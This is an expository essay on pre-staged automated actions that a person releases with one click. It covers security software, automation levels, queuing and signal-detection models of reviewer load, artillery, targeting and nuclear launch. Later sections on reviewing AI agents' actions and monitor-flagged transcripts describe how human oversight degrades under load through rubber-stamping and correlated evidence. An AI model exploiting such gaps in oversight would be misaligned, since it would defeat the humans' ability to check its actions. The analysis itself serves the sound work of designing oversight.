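# Pre-staged actions and one-click human release

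## What it means to prepare an action and leave the release to a person

In pre-staging, a machine detects an event, works out a response, and prepares it so that it needs only a person's approval to run. The person approves or rejects it, often with a single click. Gun batteries, nuclear forces, targeting software, AI agents and security operations centers (the teams that watch an organization's computers for intrusions) all use versions of this arrangement. The prepared action awaiting a decision is a *proposal*, the human act that lets it run is the *release*, and the person who releases or rejects it is the *reviewer*.

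Suppose a company laptop connects to an address on a list of servers that criminals use to control infected machines. A program on the laptop reports the connection to the company's security software, which matches it to the list. The software looks up the laptop's owner, pulls the log of programs that ran in the past hour, and finds that an email attachment started the program that made the connection. It follows a playbook, a predefined sequence of steps for this kind of event. Software that runs playbooks is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. The playbook prescribes isolation, which cuts the laptop off from the network except for one channel to the security team. The software fills in the command with the laptop's identifier and holds it for a person to release.

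A card now appears on an analyst's screen with the laptop's name, its owner, the server, the relevant log lines and a button marked "Isolate". The analyst is busy with another case and opens the card six minutes later. She reads it, checks that the owner does not belong to the team that tests the company's defenses, and clicks. The software sends the command, and the laptop is disconnected from the network.

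### The steps of a response

That sequence has nine steps, and pre-staging changes the place of only some of them.

| Step | In the laptop case | Does pre-staging move it ahead of the human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The software matches the server to the list | No, it was there already |
| Identify | The software finds the owner and the program responsible | Yes |
| Choose | Isolation, and not a password reset or a phone call | Yes |
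| Prepare | The software fills in the command | Yes |
| Notify | The card appears | No, but it now follows preparation instead of detection |
| Wait for the reviewer | The analyst finishes another case | No |
| Review | She reads the card and checks the owner | No |
| Release | She clicks | No |
| Execute | The laptop loses its connection | No, it follows the release |

Without pre-staging, the analyst would get only an alert right after the match. She would then have to look up the owner, open the logs, decide what to do, find the laptop in a management console and issue the command herself. Pre-staging saves her that work but does not bring her to the screen any sooner. The *authorization latency* is the time between a proposal being ready and its release. Here it includes the six minutes in which nobody looked at the card.

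Human-factors researchers usually divide the sequence into four stages. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and implementing it. In *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) divide a control-room operator's work in much the same way, into detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. Neither list includes waiting, because both describe kinds of work, but waiting may account for more of a delay than any of the four stages.

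When a program prepares an action for a person to release, it takes over the choice of response as well as the clerical work, and the change in who chooses matters more. The analyst says yes or no to one proposal instead of weighing isolation against a password reset, a call to the owner, or doing nothing for the moment. This is an example of a general claim by Parasuraman and colleagues that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The analyst's work goes from investigating to judging an investigation that a program has already finished.

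O'Hara and Higgins give several reasons for keeping people in highly automated plants. Some functions have consequences serious enough to call for human judgment. Events occur that the designers did not foresee, and someone has to take over when the automation fails. All three reasons apply to the laptop. The list of hostile servers may be out of date, or the laptop may be running a display in an operating theater, and the software may have no record of either.

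### Consent, veto and approval in advance

The laptop's software used a *consent design*, in which nothing happens unless the reviewer releases the proposal. The human-factors literature calls this management by consent. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of airline pilots, defines it as a strategy in which the automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit consent. A lower-stakes example appears in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers tools that share data analysis between a person and a program. One such tool sorts documents into topics and proposes merging or splitting groups of them. When the user clicks an accept button, the tool makes the change and updates its models.

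In a *veto design*, the action runs after a set time unless the reviewer stops it, as elevator doors close unless somebody presses the button that holds them open. The corresponding term in the literature is management by exception, which the pilot survey uses slightly more broadly, for any automation that can initiate actions on its own, with or without a countdown.

A person approves a *pre-authorized action* beforehand for a whole class of events, so nobody releases it when one occurs. The company's head of security might sign a rule that immediately disconnects any office laptop that contacts a listed server. Nuclear plants have long handled some emergencies this way, with safety systems that start when readings cross a limit and operators who handle the follow-up. A person still exercises control, but earlier. In its guidance on human control of AI and autonomous systems, the University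 of York distinguishes control during operation, by intervening and overriding, from control before operation, by assessing whether the technology is safe, legal and well enough understood to deploy. Pre-authorization relies entirely on the assessment before operation.

The usual scale for such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed levels of automation to counter the common belief that a system is either automated or not. Later writers mostly reproduce the ten levels as Parasuraman and colleagues gave them in 2000. The list below paraphrases them and adds the three designs.

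| Level | What the computer does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a short list | |
| 4 | Recommends one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees | Consent design |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time unless the person objects | Veto design |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Pre-authorized action |
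| 8 | Acts, and reports when the person asks | Pre-authorized action |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | Pre-authorized action |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | |

According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), even the lowest levels of the 1978 scale included a computer, which carried out the decision after the person had done the rest of the job. At level 1 of the 2000 version, by contrast, the machine does nothing. The 1978 scale suits pre-staging rather well, because execution by machine is its ordinary case and the remaining question is how much of the earlier work the machine also does.

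Pre-staging in the strict sense starts at level 5, where the command is ready and runs once the analyst agrees. At level 4, she reads "isolate this laptop" and has to do it herself. Pre-authorized action fits the scale less neatly, because the levels describe what happens at the moment of action and whether anyone is told about it, but not what a person approved beforehand. A rule that covers only office laptops and listed servers is far from level 10, even if nobody is watching when it runs.

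Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted the scale to weapons and reduced it to five levels. At level 1, which he calls the ideal, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. Level 3 is a consent design, in which the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At level 4, the person has only a restricted time to veto, and at level 5 the program selects and attacks with no human involvement. Consent design ranks two levels below the ideal because the program has already selected the target when the person is asked to approve.

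Some critics complained that the ten-level scale gave designers no guidance, to which the textbook replies that the original paper was never meant to give any. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a deeper objection, calling the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line implies that every gain in automation is a loss of human control. The paper proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and argues that designers should aim to be high on both. Consent designs seem to fit this goal, since the software does nearly all the work and the analyst can still stop any of it. But how much control she has in practice depends on whether she uses that authority, which neither the single line nor the two axes can settle from the design alone.

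### When nobody answers

A consent design and a veto design can look almost the same on the screen, with the same card and the same evidence, but they behave differently when nobody responds. Suppose the laptop contacts the hostile server at three in the morning, while the only analyst on shift is on the phone about something else. Under a consent design, the proposal stays in the queue and the laptop stays connected until somebody gets to it. Under a veto design with a five-minute window, the software isolates the laptop at five past three. In each design, the result is the same whether the analyst has fallen asleep, is hesitating, or never saw the card because the screen failed to load it.

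The better default is the one whose mistakes do less harm. A consent design gives a real intruder extra time while the analyst decides, whereas a veto design cuts off somebody's working machine when the match is false. Isolating a laptop is easy to undo, which favors a veto. The irreversibility of a missile launch is a strong argument for consent, although each second of waiting may do serious harm to a battery under attack.

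A veto design limits how long authorization can take, because the action goes ahead when the veto window closes. A consent design has no such limit, and queuing models can estimate how long its waits become as proposals pile up. But a veto window must also leave enough time for review, since people can override a machine only where they have "the time, knowledge and skills to do so", according to University of York guidance. If the window is shorter than the time it takes to read the card, the action is pre-authorized and only delayed. If the window lasts several hours, the delay may be no shorter than under consent.

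Even with a sensible window, a reviewer can struggle to decide when to step in. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, studies plans that would turn air traffic controllers into managers of exceptions, who would face what its subtitle calls a dilemma. Stepping in early means overruling the machine on thin evidence, but waiting for better evidence uses up the time in which stepping in would help. A consent design avoids this dilemma because the action waits for the reviewer's approval, though the intruder keeps control of the laptop while she hesitates.

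### Approving and checking

One reason reviewers may fail to check is *automation bias*, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion and to discount contrary information, even when that information is correct. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a version of Sharkey's text published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), traces the bias to automatic reasoning, which is quick and unreflective. This kind of reasoning works with the evidence in front of it and ignores what is absent. In the paper's example, an operator may take a man firing a rifle for a hostile target, when a look around would have shown him shooting at a wolf that was hunting his goats. A proposal card readily produces this effect because it presents a tidy case for one action and leaves out whatever the software did not collect.

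*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A reviewer pays less attention to the two hundredth isolation card of the month than to the third, particularly if all the earlier ones were right. Habituation develops only with repetition, whereas automation bias can affect the very first proposal a reviewer sees. O'Hara and Higgins list a closely related problem among the known problems of highly automated systems: confidence in the automation can lead to complacency and a loss of vigilance.

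It is reasonable to trust software that is nearly always right. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) identifies the danger as trust that does not match the automation's reliability. According to the paper, this mismatch matters more when a machine proposes decisions or takes actions than when it only gathers and analyzes information. Pre-staging shifts the work of proposing decisions and taking actions to the machine.

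These tendencies can lead to *rubber-stamping*, which means releasing proposals without a check that could have led to rejection. A two-second glance is such a check if the reviewer would have spotted a wrong owner, but five minutes spent looking at log lines she cannot read is not.

A careful reviewer and one who approves everything can be hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A careful analyst rejects those 10 and releases the rest, so her *approval rate*, the share of all proposals she releases, is 99%. A colleague who clicks through everything has an approval rate of 100%. A third analyst, who has heard that management worries about high approval rates, rejects 10 proposals at random and also ends up at 99%. The three differ in their *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects. It is 100% for the careful analyst, zero for the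 colleague, and on average 1% for the third analyst.

A high approval rate can therefore mean either that the proposals are good or that reviewers aren't checking them. To compute a catch rate, an organization has to know which proposals were wrong, and it seldom knows this at the time. It can instead run a *seeded test*, in which it puts a deliberately wrong but harmless proposal in the queue and records whether the reviewer rejects it.

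### Delay removed, checking kept

The value of pre-staging depends on how much delay it removes and whether the person releasing the action still checks it first. The two are linked because time spent checking is part of the delay.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the analyst in the laptop example starts from a bare alert. She takes 6 minutes to get to the case and 12 to investigate, choose and issue the command, for a total of 18. With a prepared proposal, she still takes 6 minutes to get to the case but only 2 to review the card, for a total of 8. If she clicks without reading, the total falls to about 6. A manager who timed only the whole response would rate the last case best, even though only 10 of the 12 minutes saved came from having the software do the preparation and the other 2 came from skipping the review.

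Checking can also use up the time saved. The evidence on the card comes from the same software that chose isolation, so a mistake in identifying the laptop would probably affect both. To catch it, the analyst would have to consult another source, perhaps the company's equipment register or the laptop's owner. The more independent her check is, the more of the original 12 minutes it takes. How far a reviewer can rely on the prepared evidence and still catch its errors is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a laptop and a missile battery.

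If reviewers turn out to release everything, the consent design has little advantage over a pre-authorized rule. It lets through the same errors, and it still gives the intruder the six minutes before anyone clicks.

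## What timing and error models predict

The simplest timing model adds up the steps in the laptop analyst's 18-minute response. If pre-staging removes a share f of the total response time T and leaves the other steps unchanged, the response takes (1 − f)T, which is faster by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Pre-staging removed 10 of the analyst's 18 minutes, or 56%, so the response became 2.25 times as fast. That factor is an upper limit, because the software itself takes some time, and the analyst may need longer to read a finished investigation than to recall one she did herself.

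The formula is Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup a program gets from extra processors when part of it must run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI agents, with the agents as the processors and the work that needs fresh human judgment as the sequential part. If that work is a tenth of the task, even unlimited agents can make the task at most ten times as fast. In the laptop case, an engineer who cuts the software's lookups from ten seconds to one saves nine seconds out of the remaining eight minutes.

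*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues that the speed-up from AI assistance cannot exceed the time a task takes unaided divided by the time people spend specifying it, waiting for the output and checking it. One of its examples is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, on which OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, and redoing the outputs that fail reduces it to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. A more accurate model would leave less to redo, but the limit would remain 3.6 times as long as experts spent the same time reviewing each output.

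### The wait for a reviewer

The six minutes before the analyst opened the card depend on how much other work she has, which pre-staging can change. Adding up the steps treats that time as fixed. Queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of the wait. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies it to teams of remote pilots who share several aircraft.

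The standard starting point is the M/M/1 queue, which assumes random arrivals and random review times (the two Ms) and a single reviewer (the 1). Proposals arrive at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can clear μ an hour, so an average review takes 1/μ hours. She reviews them in order of arrival. If λ is at least μ, the queue grows without limit.

For smaller λ, the mean wait follows in two steps. A new proposal finds on average L others ahead of it, including the one under review. Each of them takes another 1/μ on average, even the one the reviewer has already started, because the model assumes exponentially distributed review times, for which the expected remainder is the same however long a review has lasted. The mean wait is therefore W = L/μ. Little's law, a general result about queues, makes L equal to the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a proposal spends waiting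 and under review, so L = λ(W + 1/μ). Putting this into the first equation and solving for W gives

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

Suppose the average review takes 2 minutes, so that μ is 30 an hour.

| Proposals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Mean wait plus review | Finished within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 min | 4 min | 92% |
| 21 | 70% | 4.7 min | 6.7 min | 78% |
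| 27 | 90% | 18 min | 20 min | 39% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 min | 60 min | 15% |

Raising the rate from 15 to 27 proposals an hour multiplies the wait by nine, and raising it to 29 more than triples the wait again. A busy reviewer has little spare time to clear a chance cluster of proposals, so each cluster delays everything behind it.

Now suppose that junior analysts used to spend 10 minutes preparing each response before passing it to a senior reviewer, who received 15 an hour. A response took 14 minutes on average: 10 of preparation, 2 of waiting and 2 of review. The company then buys software that prepares responses almost instantly. Since preparation no longer takes up anybody's time, the software also prepares responses to minor alerts that the junior analysts used to ignore, and the reviewer now receives 27 an hour. The average response now takes 20 minutes, because the software saves 10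 minutes of preparation but adds 16 minutes of waiting.

The company would have benefited at any load below about 26 alerts an hour. Even at 27 it may be satisfied, because 12 more alerts an hour now get a response. But serious alerts wait behind minor ones unless the software puts them first.

Pre-staging has the opposite effect when it removes work from the reviewer. Suppose she receives 4 cases an hour and used to spend 10 minutes preparing each one and 2 minutes checking it. She could clear only 5 an hour, so the average case took 60 minutes, 48 of them in the queue. Without the preparation she can clear 30 an hour, and the average falls to 2.3 minutes. The sum-of-steps model would have predicted 50 minutes, because it subtracts the 10 minutes of preparation and assumes the queueing time stays the same.

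According to Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) in *Queue & AI*, AI help stabilizes an overloaded team only if the human time for review, plus the expected time for repairing errors that slip through, is less than the time for doing the task by hand. Waits also depend on how much task times vary. In their worked example, a task takes 1 hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15% of the outputs come back later for lengthy repair, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. With one task arriving every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 for the team with AI, although the AI team spends less time per task. The AI team has the shorter queue only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, where the manual team is close to overload.

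### Deadlines and attention

A battery under attack or a company with an intruder cares less about the average than about whether the release comes in time. The same queue gives that probability too. The number of proposals ahead of a new one follows a geometric distribution, and a geometrically random number of exponential review times adds up to another exponential time, with rate μ − λ. The chance that waiting and review together take no longer than a deadline d is

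1 − exp(−(μ − λ)d).

With a 10-minute deadline, the reviewer finishes in time in about 92% of cases when she receives 15 proposals an hour, and in 39% when she receives 27. To reach 95%, she could accept only 12 an hour, which would leave her idle 60% of the time. Managers who staff for efficiency will tend to see that idle time as waste.

In a veto design with a 10-minute window, an action runs if the reviewer has not decided on it in time. At 27 actions an hour, as many as 61% could run this way. The true share would be somewhat lower, because each action that runs on its own leaves the queue and shortens the wait for the others.

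The M/M/1 model also assumes that the reviewer starts on the next proposal the instant she is free, but people often do not. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had 12 people each supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft and separated three sources of waiting. The smallest was the queue that the formula describes, where an aircraft with a problem waited an average of 35 seconds behind another aircraft. The average wait was 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on the problem and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed it. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the calmer sessions and 72% in the busier ones. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the seconds do not carry over to other settings, and only three people used each version of the interface.

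Cummings and Mitchell predicted how many aircraft one person can handle by adapting a formula devised for ground robots. The formula was NT/IT + 1, where NT is the time a vehicle can go without attention and IT is the time an operator needs to put it right. If a vehicle runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can handle 6. Cummings and Mitchell included the time a vehicle waits for the operator in IT. If each vehicle waits 2 minutes, the number drops to 3.5. With the waits from their experiment, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the interface. The smallest drop, 36%, came from a veto design, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Automating the routine actions did not ensure that operators noticed the unexpected ones.

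They also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In the example above, 70% corresponds to 21 proposals an hour.

Some workloads far exceed any such limit. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. They read them after the fact, so nothing waits for their review. If every flagged transcript needed a release that took 2 minutes, the releases would take about 3,300 hours a week, or more than 80 full-time jobs even with no slack.

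*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on the total time that an institution's reviewers spend on review in each period, for instance 100 hours a week. The cap protects reviewers from overload however much work arrives, but it does not shorten the backlog, which stays bounded only if the admitted work averages less than the cap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Adding a second reviewer to the queue of 27 proposals an hour cuts the mean wait from 18 minutes to about half a minute.

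### When the release step pays

All these minutes buy a chance to stop a wrong action. Compare a consent design with the alternative of letting every proposal run as soon as it is ready. Each proposal is wrong with some probability, the reviewer catches a wrong one at her catch rate, and each catch avoids some harm. Against this stand the good proposals she rejects by mistake and the delay she imposes on the rest. The release step is worth having if, per proposal,

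share wrong × catch rate × harm > share good × false rejection rate × cost of a rejected good proposal + cost of delay.

If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer lets 2 of them through at a catch rate of 90% and 18 at a catch rate of 10%. To put a value on the difference, suppose, with invented figures, that each wrong action would do $10,000 of damage, that the reviewer also rejects 10 of the 980 good proposals at a cost of $1,000 each, and that delay costs $50 per proposal.

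| | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| Good proposals rejected | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Delay | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Net value of the release step | +$120,000 | −$40,000 |

The release step breaks even at a catch rate of 30%. The two reviewers' approval rates barely show the difference, at 97.2% and 98.8%.

The cost of delay in this calculation depends on the queue. If the $50 covers 4 minutes of waiting and review, the load is 15 proposals an hour. At 27 an hour, each proposal takes 20 minutes and costs $250, or $250,000 for the thousand. Even a perfect reviewer could prevent only $200,000 of harm, so no catch rate justifies the release step at that load.

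Whether human review is worth the delay depends largely on the harm a wrong action would do. Wrongly isolating a laptop may cost an afternoon of an employee's time, say $200, so the 20 wrong isolations would cost $4,000. A delay costing even $5 per proposal outweighs that. One wrong missile launch would outweigh every other figure in the table, so even a reviewer who catches only 10% of errors might be worth keeping.

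Someone who cannot estimate the cost of the harm can still calculate the cost at which the decision changes. Lijo calculates this for AI-assisted work and calls it the break-even defect cost. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. In the example above, a 90% catch rate justifies the release step if a wrong action does more than about $3,300 of damage. At a 10% catch rate, the damage must exceed $30,000.

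Lijo also models how long a sensible reviewer should check. The model assumes that the chance of missing an error decays exponentially with checking time, as in the classical theory of searching for a hidden object. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with when missed, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, a reviewer who checks for the optimal time still lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whatever the initial error rate.

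In 1,000 proposals, 8 or 9 wrong ones therefore get through whether the software made 20 errors or 10. The reviewer catches 11 or 12 of the 20, but only 1 or 2 of the 10. She is less thorough when there are fewer errors to find, which is reasonable given the trade-offs she faces. A low catch rate can therefore result from careful calculation as well as from rubber-stamping, and the two call for different remedies.

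The calculation goes wrong when the reviewer overestimates the software. If she thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, and the true rate is above about 8.5%, she saves about 12 minutes a task at first but loses about 33 once the extra errors are counted. If she underestimates the software by the same factor, she loses only about 7 minutes.

### A second judge with the same evidence

The table above set the reviewer's catch rate at 90% and her false rejection rate at about 1%, as if she could choose each separately. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, links the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI.

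A reviewer's suspicion varies from proposal to proposal, around a low average for good proposals and a higher average for wrong ones. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes it as "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer". Her *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which she rejects. A stricter (lower) criterion catches more wrong proposals but also rejects more good ones. Only higher sensitivity can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

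Suppose her sensitivity is 2. Of 1,000 proposals with 20 wrong, she can reach the following results, depending on where she puts the criterion.

| Catch rate | Wrong proposals stopped | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 231 |
| 64% | 13 | 49 |
| 37% | 7 | 10 |

At a 90% catch rate, 231 of the 249 proposals she rejects are good. At $1,000 for each good proposal rejected, these mistakes cost more than the harm she prevents. She would need a sensitivity of about 3.6 to keep the 90% catch rate and reject only 10 good proposals, as in the earlier example.

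Her errors outnumber her catches so heavily because there are 49 good proposals for every wrong one. With the costs in the example, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who uses the best criterion catches 58% of wrong proposals and rejects about 36 good ones. The release step then earns about $30,000. If the software improves until only 2 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer should become far more reluctant to reject, and her catch rate at the new best criterion falls to 17%. She then prevents about $3,400 of harm, far less than the $50,000 cost of delay. When wrong proposals are rarer, there is less harm to prevent, and any given level of suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm.

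Her sensitivity also matters less if she sees only what the software saw. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed an automated alarm and a person as two observers of partly correlated noisy channels, so some of the noise that misleads the alarm also misleads the person. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, describe how a group's best possible performance depends on the number of observers, their individual sensitivities and the correlation among their observations. For two observers of equal sensitivity d′ whose noise has correlation r, the best combined sensitivity is d′ × √(2/(1 + r)). If each has a sensitivity of 2, the pair reaches 2.83 when their noise is independent, 2.31 when the correlation is 0.5, 2.05 when it is 0.9, and 2 when it is 1, the same as one observer alone.

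In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), participants watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The more information the person and the alarm shared, the lower their joint sensitivity. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when information was shared, which Elvers and Elrif thought was the more typical condition in real life.

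A proposal card comes close to that condition, since its evidence comes from the software that chose the action. The correlation need not be complete, because the reviewer may reason better than the software from the same facts. For example, she could notice that the suspicious program is the company's own backup tool. With only the card, she can correct faulty reasoning but not faulty data.

The card may also change how much evidence the analyst considers sufficient. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that a ready recommendation shifts this threshold, whereas support that presents evidence about hypotheses leaves it about where it is without any AI. One way around this is to collect the person's judgment separately and combine it with the machine's afterwards, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports improves accuracy. In a release queue, that would mean asking the analyst what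 she would do before showing her the proposal, which would give her back much of the work that pre-staging had removed.

Designers can also adjust the software's threshold. According to Sorkin and Woods, alarms are usually set to perform best on their own. They showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the alarm and the person together, and that accounting for the person's workload can bring large gains. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, summarize the result this way: the pair may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low. When real events are rare, a low rate is hard to achieve without missing some of them. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. Security software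 with a low threshold catches more intruders, but it also sends the reviewer more proposals, a larger share of them wrong.

### The weakest assumptions

Attacks and bad software updates can make proposals arrive in bursts, not at random as the M/M/1 queue assumes. A single intrusion can set off dozens of alerts within a minute. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for irregular arrivals, which multiplies the M/M/1 wait by the average of two measures, the variability of gaps between arrivals and of review times. Both equal 1 in the M/M/1 queue. If bursts raise the arrival measure to 4, the 18-minute wait at 27 proposals an hour becomes about 45 minutes. With random arrivals, the wait would fall from 18 minutes to 9 if every review took exactly 2 minutes.

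A more doubtful assumption is that the average review takes 2 minutes however long the queue is. A reviewer who sees 29 cards waiting will probably hurry. If she cuts her average to 1 minute, she can clear 60 cards an hour, and the mean wait at 29 proposals an hour drops from 58 minutes to less than one. An organization's records might therefore show quick releases instead of the long waits in the table, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors.

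In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for a reviewer to hurry when the queue grows. Each minute of review delays every proposal behind it, so checking a proposal causes more total delay when the queue is longer, and the reviewer passes more proposals unread. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the load. The reviewer then skips drafts whose chance of error looks lower than 33%, up from 11%, even though more of the drafts are now risky.

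The break-even calculation assumes a fixed catch rate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose catch rate falls with load. The reviewer catches everything up to a set number of reviews, the capacity, and then the catch rate drops 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. A program scored 125 actions of the kind that AI coding agents take, such as deploying software or deleting files, and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 22% and 39%. These rates are high because Turan chose hard cases that the program scored poorly, but at every capacity tested, sending all the actions to the reviewer was worse than sending only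 some.

The same curve can replace the fixed catch rate in the queue example. With a capacity of 50 reviews, an eight-hour shift and full recovery overnight, the reviewer's average catch rate over the shift is 66% at 15 proposals an hour and 46% at 27 an hour, while the mean wait rises from 2 minutes to 18. Turan assumed the shape of the curve and did not fit it to people, so the percentages are only illustrations. They are probably too high, since a real reviewer also misses things at the start of the shift.

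## What procedures and system designs stage, and who releases

In the models, the value of a release step depends on how much of the response is ready beforehand, how long the reviewer has, and how much damage a wrong release causes. Field manuals, official guidance and product documentation supply these facts for real systems. They are good evidence of what designers intended the machine to prepare and the person to decide, but not of how people behave. An observer may look away from the target his manual tells him to watch, and users may click an approval button without reading the text above it.

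### Guns and planned targets

Artillery units staged actions long before software did. A forward observer, a soldier placed where he can see the enemy, radios a *call for fire* to a fire direction center. The center converts his target location into settings for the guns, and the gun crews aim, load and fire. The US Army's *FM 6-30*, a field manual for observers, treats delay as a main threat because late fire may have too little effect. It recommends planning fire in advance, streamlining the call for fire and keeping unnecessary messages off the radio.

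In a call for fire, the observer can specify who decides when the guns fire. HonestMOS's *call for fire*, an unofficial guide for soldiers, says new observers forget this part. If the observer says "at my command", the crews load the guns and wait until he says "Fire". If he says "when ready", the center fires as soon as the guns are ready. He can also ask for "time on target", which schedules the rounds to land together at a set time. The default is "when ready", so the guns wait for his order only if he asks for that.

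Ships that fire at targets on land use the same words. According to *At My Command*, a short reference page on naval gunfire, the ship reports "ready" before each round and the observer answers "fire". This continues for the whole mission unless the observer cancels it, so an observer who corrects the aim over five rounds must release each one.

The observer's release mainly controls timing. According to HonestMOS, firing when ready works well if the observer is already looking at the place where the rounds will land, and badly if he is not. His release can also stop the fire if something has changed, such as a civilian truck driving up or the enemy leaving. It is a poor check on anything else. The observer chose the target himself, so if he misread his map, he will release the fire just as confidently. He also does not see the gun settings, and the word "ready" does not reveal a mistake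 in them. In the laptop case, a person judged what the software proposed, whereas here the person who proposes the fire also releases it, after other people prepare it.

A *priority target* takes the preparation further. A commander names one target that takes precedence over all others. Whenever the crews have no other mission, they keep the guns aimed at it with ammunition at hand, ready to fire on a brief message from the observer. Infantry in a defensive position usually have a similar arrangement called final protective fire, a prepared barrier of shells just in front of their own line. Because a gun can point in only one direction, a unit holds one priority target at a time, and its crews must re-aim at it after firing any other mission. Software seldom has this constraint. A security program can hold a thousand proposals ready at once, so the limit becomes how many a person can review.

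American joint targeting doctrine, which all the services share, stages the planning but not the weapon. It divides planned targets into scheduled and on-call ones. The staff know where a scheduled target is and set a time to strike it. For an *on-call target*, they plan the action but not the time, because they expect to locate the target later. A typical example is a mobile missile launcher that the staff know exists but cannot yet find. They can choose a suitable weapon, estimate the likely harm to civilians and obtain legal advice days ahead.

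When a sensor detects the launcher, the staff switch to the faster process that doctrine prescribes for fleeting targets, which runs through finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Most of the targeting step is already done, but the staff must still confirm that the vehicle is the one in the plan, that its surroundings match the plan's assumptions, and that the authority to strike still holds. Some of these checks cannot be done in advance. A staff officer can estimate on Monday how many people live near a road, but not whether a bus will be passing on Thursday when the launcher appears. The plan therefore saves the most time on questions whose answers change slowly, and the person who releases has to concentrate on those whose answers may have changed since the plan was written.

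### Land-based nuclear missiles

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, nearly all of them ready to launch within minutes of an order. Almost everything about their use is prepared in peacetime. Planners at US Strategic Command write a set of options, each assigning weapons to targets. A military aide who accompanies the president carries a summary of the options in a briefcase. Only the president can order a launch, and neither the secretary of defense nor Congress has to agree.

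The president picks an option and confirms his or her identity with codes from a card. A command center, normally the one in the Pentagon, turns the choice into an emergency action message, a short coded order in a fixed format that every launch crew can read the same way. Because the format is also pre-staged, nobody has to draft, explain or interpret the order.

Each crew has two officers in an underground launch control center. They decode the message separately and compare it with sealed codes from a locked safe. If the codes match, the officers enter the code that unlocks the missiles and turn their keys at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. For an immediate launch, a second crew in another center must do the same.

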